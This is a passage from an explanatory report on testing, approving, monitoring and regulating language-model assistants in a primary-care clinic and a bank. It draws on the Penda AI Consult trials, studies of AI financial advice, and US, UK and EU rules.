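Penda also had to change how people worked. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for any warning to help, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits. Managers tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. After the changes, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

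The study covered 39,849 visits, with about half of the clinicians at each clinic randomly assigned to have the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had used it. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool:

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
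| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

The reduction in history-taking errors nearly doubled, from 16.7% in the first month to 31.8% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit much of the overall improvement to the coaching. That is plausible, but Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

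Judging from the published figures, the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed about treatment errors only somewhat more often than chance, so these rates depend heavily on judgement. The raters saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

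### Whether patients recovered more often

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial at Penda's clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians didn't.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it.

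Experts did rate the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. Better decisions may have had little effect on the main result because about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so any clinicians in the comparison group who had used the tool before could have narrowed the gap by applying what they learned.

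A tool can also help a few people a lot without changing the average much. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. She says AI Consult led her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem. One story can't show how often the tool helps, but a 14-day measure of treatment failure might not count this case.

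### What customers write and whether they follow the advice

Customers leave out facts about their money, as patients leave out symptoms. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing. The participants' descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

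The researchers gave these prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice for life. The model recommended putting a larger share of money in diversified stock funds when men had written the prompts than when women had. To find out why, they added "I am a man" or the equivalent for women to otherwise identical prompts. The label explained about a third of the gap, and differences in what men and women had written explained the rest. Deleting a customer's gender from the prompt would therefore leave most of the gap.

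A structured prompt with complete financial details led to steadier spending over a simulated lifetime and less reliance on rules of thumb. The prompt also told the model to act as a trained adviser, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the details from the effect of the role.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such advice on 400 South Korean employees. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation and could revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 40% of the money in risky products and the other put 80%, the two groups' average shares in risky products would end up about 15 percentage points apart.

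Most participants (81%) changed their portfolios, typically by about half as much as suggested. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their expected return for that risk. Both recommendations were based on the same product information, so a bank's choice of model could affect its customers' savings even if few of them follow the advice fully.

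People also struggle to judge the advice. In the user study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants made better decisions with an adviser that adapted to their preferences, but trusted a worse adviser just as much. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) gave 285 American adults the same recommendation but varied its writing style and stated source. Style had the stronger effect on how safe the advice seemed. A system prompt that asks for an expert tone could therefore make a bad answer more convincing.

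The organisation's instructions matter even when the customer writes the question. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), a model told to correct a financial misconception weakened people's belief in it for at least ten days. A model told only to discuss the misconception did no better than leaving people to reflect alone, and it made more people hold the mistaken belief firmly.

### What British consumers understand

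For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 British consumers in April 2026 and found that 16% used AI for personal finance. Among people who had used it to choose a financial product, 62% to 80% said they compared its advice with other information and 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion, depending on the product.

Far fewer people (40%) knew that they would have no formal route to redress if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. Of those who used AI for personal finance, 41% wrongly believed they would have some protection, such as being able to take the case to the Financial Ombudsman, compared with 21% of all consumers.

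A separate FCA survey in July covered investors aged 18 to 40. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* (2026) reports that 56% trusted AI tools to help with investing, compared with 47% for television and radio. *Millions turn to AI for financial advice despite FCA warnings* (Abdi, 2026) reports that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* explains that the regulator doesn't cover general-purpose tools, but would probably cover one built specifically to give financial advice. A bank therefore can't assume that its own assistant is exempt.

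Evidence about behaviour is much thinner in finance than in medicine. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who followed the advice, Choi and colleagues used a hypothetical pension, and the FCA relied on what people said they did. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) examined three months of real ChatGPT and Gemini conversations and found that people mostly used the chatbots to inform and shape financial decisions, but the conversations don't show what people then did with their money. Choi and colleagues cite a field experiment with savings-bank customers, though it used a purpose-built system. None of these studies tracked borrowers as they took on debt or tested whether a credit officer notices a payment missing from a summary.

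### Three ways to reduce the loss

An organisation can teach people to write better prompts, have the system ask them questions, or run the model on the record without waiting for a question.

| Remedy | What it could fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching users to prompt | Missing facts and leading questions | People who never take the training, and ignored advice |
| Structured questions | Missing facts | Ignored advice, and facts that no question covers |
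| Advice triggered by the record | Questions that nobody thinks to ask | Errors in the record, and ignored alerts |

Training users to write prompts has the least direct support. None of these studies randomly assigned some users to such training and compared them with untrained users. Penda's coaching helped clinicians use the tool at the right time and act on its output, but didn't teach them how to word questions. Training makes sense for staff who use an assistant every day, but a patient asking about chest pain is unlikely to have had any.

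Structured questions suit patients and customers better, because they often don't know which facts matter and the organisation does. Choukhmane and colleagues got better results with a structured prompt, which is encouraging, but they filled in the details themselves. Real customers may skip questions or guess. A form should therefore be short and leave room for free text. Both the form and the assistant's clarifying questions should ask only for facts that could change the advice.

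Triggered advice has the best evidence because Penda tested it against ordinary care in two randomised comparisons. Neither comparison included the earlier button, so it is less certain that triggered advice is better than advice on request. Triggered advice also needs a good record and a professional who will act on the result, so it suits the clinic's staff and the bank's officers better than someone at home.

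### Changes to the two assistants

The clinic could add a few questions to its message form, such as when the symptom started, whether it is getting worse and which medicines the patient has taken. If the patient selects a symptom from the clinic's emergency list, the form should show the emergency advice at once, before asking anything else. The clinic could also add these lines to the assistant's prompt:

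> Begin the draft with the most important thing the patient should do and how soon. If you mention several possible causes, explain which one makes that action necessary, so the patient doesn't have to choose between them.

People had difficulty picking out the relevant condition from a model's suggestions. Software could help clinicians avoid dropping useful advice by listing each recommended action beside the draft and having them accept or reject it. The clinic should measure how long this step takes, because a long list could lead busy clinicians to accept everything.

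The bank's software can run the loan assistant as soon as a file is complete, so the officer doesn't have to write a prompt. The software could require the officer to acknowledge a missed payment or an unmatched debt before continuing, and show minor problems, such as a missing page, as notes. If every minor problem triggered a warning, officers would probably start dismissing warnings unread.

Both organisations then need to test the whole process with people. The clinic could give volunteers a scenario, let them write their own messages, and ask what they would do after reading the checked reply. The bank could remove a debt from some summaries and count how often officers notice. Each should also run the same exercise without the assistant for comparison, because participants in Bean and colleagues' study did no better with a model than with the methods they already used at home.

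## Approving a prompt and keeping it valid

A prompt's test results apply only to the system that the clinic or bank tested. The vendor can replace the model, a nurse can edit an advice sheet, or a manager can let the assistant send its own replies, all without changing the prompt. An organisation therefore needs to approve the whole system as one release and decide in advance which changes require a new approval.

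### What to record

For the patient-message assistant, the record of a release could contain these items:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The vendor and the exact version |
| Prompt | The full text, including examples and the output form |
| Sources | Every advice sheet with its date, and the search settings |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level and token limit |
| Software | The versions of the programs that check and route answers |
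| Test results | The cases, the errors by severity and any known weaknesses |
| Permitted use | Who may use the assistant, what it may read and what it may do |
| Owner | The person who can suspend it, and a deputy |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of new material for American bank examiners, describes a similar record. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) This record also covers what the system is not designed to do and when a person must review its work or suspend it.

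Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from all the files in a release. Changing a single character in any file changes the hash. If the clinic stores the hash with every draft, it can identify which release produced a reply, even if a patient complains months later.

### When the model changes and the prompt does not

Kopka and Feufel's triage experiment suggests how much a new model can matter. With the same plain prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 18.7 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1 when both used reasoning, and 6.2 points lower when neither did. By comparison, the better of the study's two new prompts raised average accuracy by 4.3 points.

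The experiment had 45 cases, so the larger drop means about eight more wrong answers per run. Other updates may improve accuracy, but the clinic can't know whether an update helped or hurt until it repeats its tests.

Many vendors offer a fixed version of a model and a name that always points to the latest one. The clinic should use the fixed version, which gives it time to test the replacement before the vendor retires the old model. It could run both models on 1,000 recent messages without showing the new drafts to patients. If the models assign different levels of urgency to 42 messages, clinicians can read those first. The clinic would still need to run the dangerous test cases, because both models can make the same mistake.

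Smaller changes need narrower tests:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Model, reasoning level or prompt wording | Everything |
| One advice sheet | Cases on that subject, and all the dangerous cases |
| The bank's lending limit | The program, using ratios just above and below the new limit |
| A new group of users, such as parents of young children | New cases from that group |
| Permission to send replies without review | Everything, against a stricter limit on severe errors |

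Each rule should be kept in only one place. Suppose the bank lowers its maximum debt-to-income ratio from 40% to 38%. The applicant in the earlier example, at 38.1%, is now over the limit. If someone updates the program but leaves the old limit in the prompt, the model could describe the application as acceptable in its explanation while the program marks it as too risky.

### What to monitor and when to stop

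Checking a random sample of drafts is a poor way to notice rare errors. The clinic's limit is one severe error in 1,000 drafts. If severe errors occur at that rate and the clinic audits 50 drafts a month, it has a 5% chance of seeing one in any given month. Even if the error rate rises tenfold, the chance is only about 40%.

Morrison Foerster's summary mentions monitoring both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm. To catch the infrequent events, the clinic can run its dangerous test cases every week and after every update, and watch for sudden changes in how the assistant behaves. For example, if the clinic receives about 200 messages a week and six are normally marked "emergency now", a week with one or none would happen by chance about once a year, so it is worth investigating. Other useful signs are the share of drafts that clinicians rewrite, the number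 of abstentions and how long urgent messages wait.

None of these figures measures harm directly. Clinicians may rewrite fewer drafts because the drafts have improved or because they have stopped reading them closely.

The clinic should write down its conditions for stopping before the assistant goes into use, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running. It could suspend the assistant if a dangerous test case fails, if the vendor changes the model without warning, or if urgent messages wait more than an hour. Its limit allows one severe error a year to reach a patient, so it should investigate the first immediately and withdraw the assistant after a second. Staff also need to practise working without the assistant, because the clinic can't return to an old release once the vendor has retired the model it used.

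### What human review can catch

With 10,000 messages a year and 250 working days, clinicians have to check 40 drafts a day. This takes two hours at three minutes per draft, or 20 minutes at 30 seconds per draft, but 30 seconds is hardly enough to read the patient's message, the draft and the relevant part of the record.

If the assistant makes ten severe errors a year and four clinicians share the checking, each will encounter one about every five months. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare. In addition, most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which a reviewer can't see by reading the draft alone. Clinicians should therefore read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before looking at the assistant's draft.

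The clinic can measure how often clinicians catch errors by planting some in drafts that the software blocks from being sent. If clinicians catch 45 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. At 78%, about two of the ten severe errors would reach patients, which is over the clinic's limit. Reviewers who know about the exercise may read more carefully than usual, so the clinic should spread the planted errors over many months.

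A human in the loop reviews each answer before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and can intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the choice may depend on the possible consequences, whether someone can reverse them, and the volume of work. The bank could let software request a missing payslip under supervision, since an unnecessary request is easy to correct. A reply telling a patient to stay at home needs approval before it is sent.

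### Controls that belong in code

Code should enforce any limit that the organisation can state exactly:

| Control | What the software does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Lets the assistant write drafts but not send them, change prescriptions or approve loans | A bad draft that a person approves |
| Dose check | Holds a draft if its dose differs from the current prescription | The prescribed dose of a drug that the patient should stop taking |
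| Ratio check | Calculates the debt-to-income ratio and compares it with the limit | A debt that appears in none of the documents |
| Mandatory escalation | Alerts a clinician when the patient selects an emergency symptom | An emergency that the patient describes in unusual words |

The software should be able to raise the urgency the model chose, but never lower it. If a patient selects chest pain and the model chooses "routine appointment", the message still goes to a person at once. If the patient selects no symptoms but the model recognises a heart attack from the description, the software keeps the urgency the model chose.

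A system's permissions can affect its risk more than how advanced it is. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises America's national banks, says a simple rule-based program that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

### American banking rules

In April 2026, American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, covers testing a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards, keeping an inventory of models and checking vendors' products. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

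The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, because the technology is new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. It therefore covers neither the loan assistant's language model nor the program that calculates the ratio, which does simple arithmetic. If the bank passed the extracted income to a statistical model that predicts defaults, the guidance would apply to that model, including the quality of its inputs.

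The bank is still responsible for controlling the assistant even though the Federal Reserve's guidance doesn't cover it. The guidance leaves each bank to determine suitable controls for such tools through its own risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management.

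The guidance describes it as sound practice for a bank to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments it makes when customising a vendor's model. This part of the guidance doesn't formally apply to prompts, but it fits them well because a system prompt is such an adjustment.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the same guidance to national banks, says the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, without waiting for new guidance. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State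 bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

The OCC followed in November with the framework that Morrison Foerster summarised. It has 16 components, including permitted use, human review, testing, monitoring and vendors, and is meant mainly for generative AI and agents. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework is still a good guide to what an examiner might ask, and a bank with a complete record of each release could answer many of those questions.

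A bank may not discriminate against applicants and must give those it refuses specific reasons, whatever software it uses. Suppose the assistant counts a car loan twice, which pushes the applicant's debt-to-income ratio over the limit, and the officer refuses the application. A letter giving "debt-to-income ratio too high" as the reason would be specific but wrong. The bank should save the summary and calculation the officer saw so it can find the mistake if the applicant disputes the decision.

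### Britain's approach

The FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones. *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that an FCA official repeated on 22 October that the regulator would not advocate new legislation. The existing rules include the Consumer Duty, which the FCA says requires firms to communicate in a way that meets customers' information needs and to provide support that meets their needs.

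Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, responded to the regulator's Mills Review of AI in retail finance in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). The FCA is including six of the review's seven recommendations in its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Rusu asked providers of general-purpose AI to add clear and consistent disclaimers to financial information and advice, but the regulator set no deadline.

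Rusu also said that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. For the loan assistant, a near miss could be a debt that it leaves out but the officer notices before making a decision. Banks often correct such errors without recording them, but recording them would help banks see whether the assistant was getting worse before a customer was harmed.

On the same day, the regulator published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice. EconoTimes reports that the examples cover comparing test results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruptions. They add no requirements, but firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology providers that develop or deploy AI agents.

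British rules also make it important to name an owner. The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), warns that a firm risks enforcement if no senior manager is clearly responsible for its AI, or if its leaders can't explain how key tools work and how the firm controls them. Outsourcing the system doesn't remove that responsibility.

### When a prompt changes a medical product

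American law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

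The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Earlier guidance favoured software that offered a list of options.

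The patient-message assistant has a reasonable case for the exemption while it drafts advice for a clinician and cites its sources. A short edit could weaken that case:

| New instruction | Condition at risk |
|---|---|
| "Assess the rash in the patient's photo." | No analysis of medical images |
| "Send the advice directly to the patient." | Recommendations go to health professionals |
| "Leave out the note on sources." | Professionals can review the basis |

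Urgent messages are harder to classify because a clinician with only seconds to act may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, even if the assistant supplies it. The clinic should get legal advice on the urgency feature before relying on the exemption, and again before any edit that changes what the assistant does or who receives its advice. Adding "This is not medical advice" wouldn't help if the assistant still gives medical advice.

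If software is already authorised as a device, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA approves it, the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application for each change. A hospital that edits a vendor's prompt could unknowingly make a change the plan doesn't cover, so it should ask the vendor which parts of the prompt it may edit.

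### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI uses that it classes as high-risk. This includes AI used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, to triage patients in emergency care, or in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. The requirements include managing risks, keeping logs and making sure that a person can oversee the system.

The original law set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for credit and emergency triage, and August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to no later than December 2, 2027 and the second to no later than August 2, 2028. Many older guides give only the original dates, so an organisation should check the current legal text before making plans.

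The loan assistant might avoid the high-risk class because the Act makes an exception for some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. But the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and profiling can include automatically evaluating someone's finances. Removing "say whether the applicant is a good risk" from the prompt strengthens the bank's argument that the exception applies, but doesn't settle it. Putting the instruction back could turn a summary into an assessment of creditworthiness.

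### Whether a prompt test provides the right evidence

A good prompt test supplies only part of what these laws and guidelines call for:

| Subject | What a prompt test can show | What else the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world outcomes (Federal Reserve guidance) | Agreement with answers that officers checked | What happened after the decisions |
| Reasons for refusing credit (US law) | Whether each figure matches a document | The officer's actual reasons |
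| Results across customer groups (FCA examples) | Whether irrelevant details change the answer | Complaints and outcomes for each group |
| Reviewing the basis for advice (US device law) | Whether the cited passages support the advice | Evidence that clinicians have time to check them |
| Oversight and logs (EU AI Act) | How the system behaved before release | Logs from real use, and staff who can stop the system |

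The Federal Reserve's guidance also describes "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get changes made. Clinicians who grade drafts without knowing which prompt produced them can provide the expertise and independence. They have influence only if the prompt's owner must record a reason for releasing it over their objections.

Evidence about outcomes takes the longest to collect because a bank may have to follow approved loans for a year or more. To check refused applications, the bank could have a second officer review a random sample of them using the original documents, without seeing the assistant's summary.
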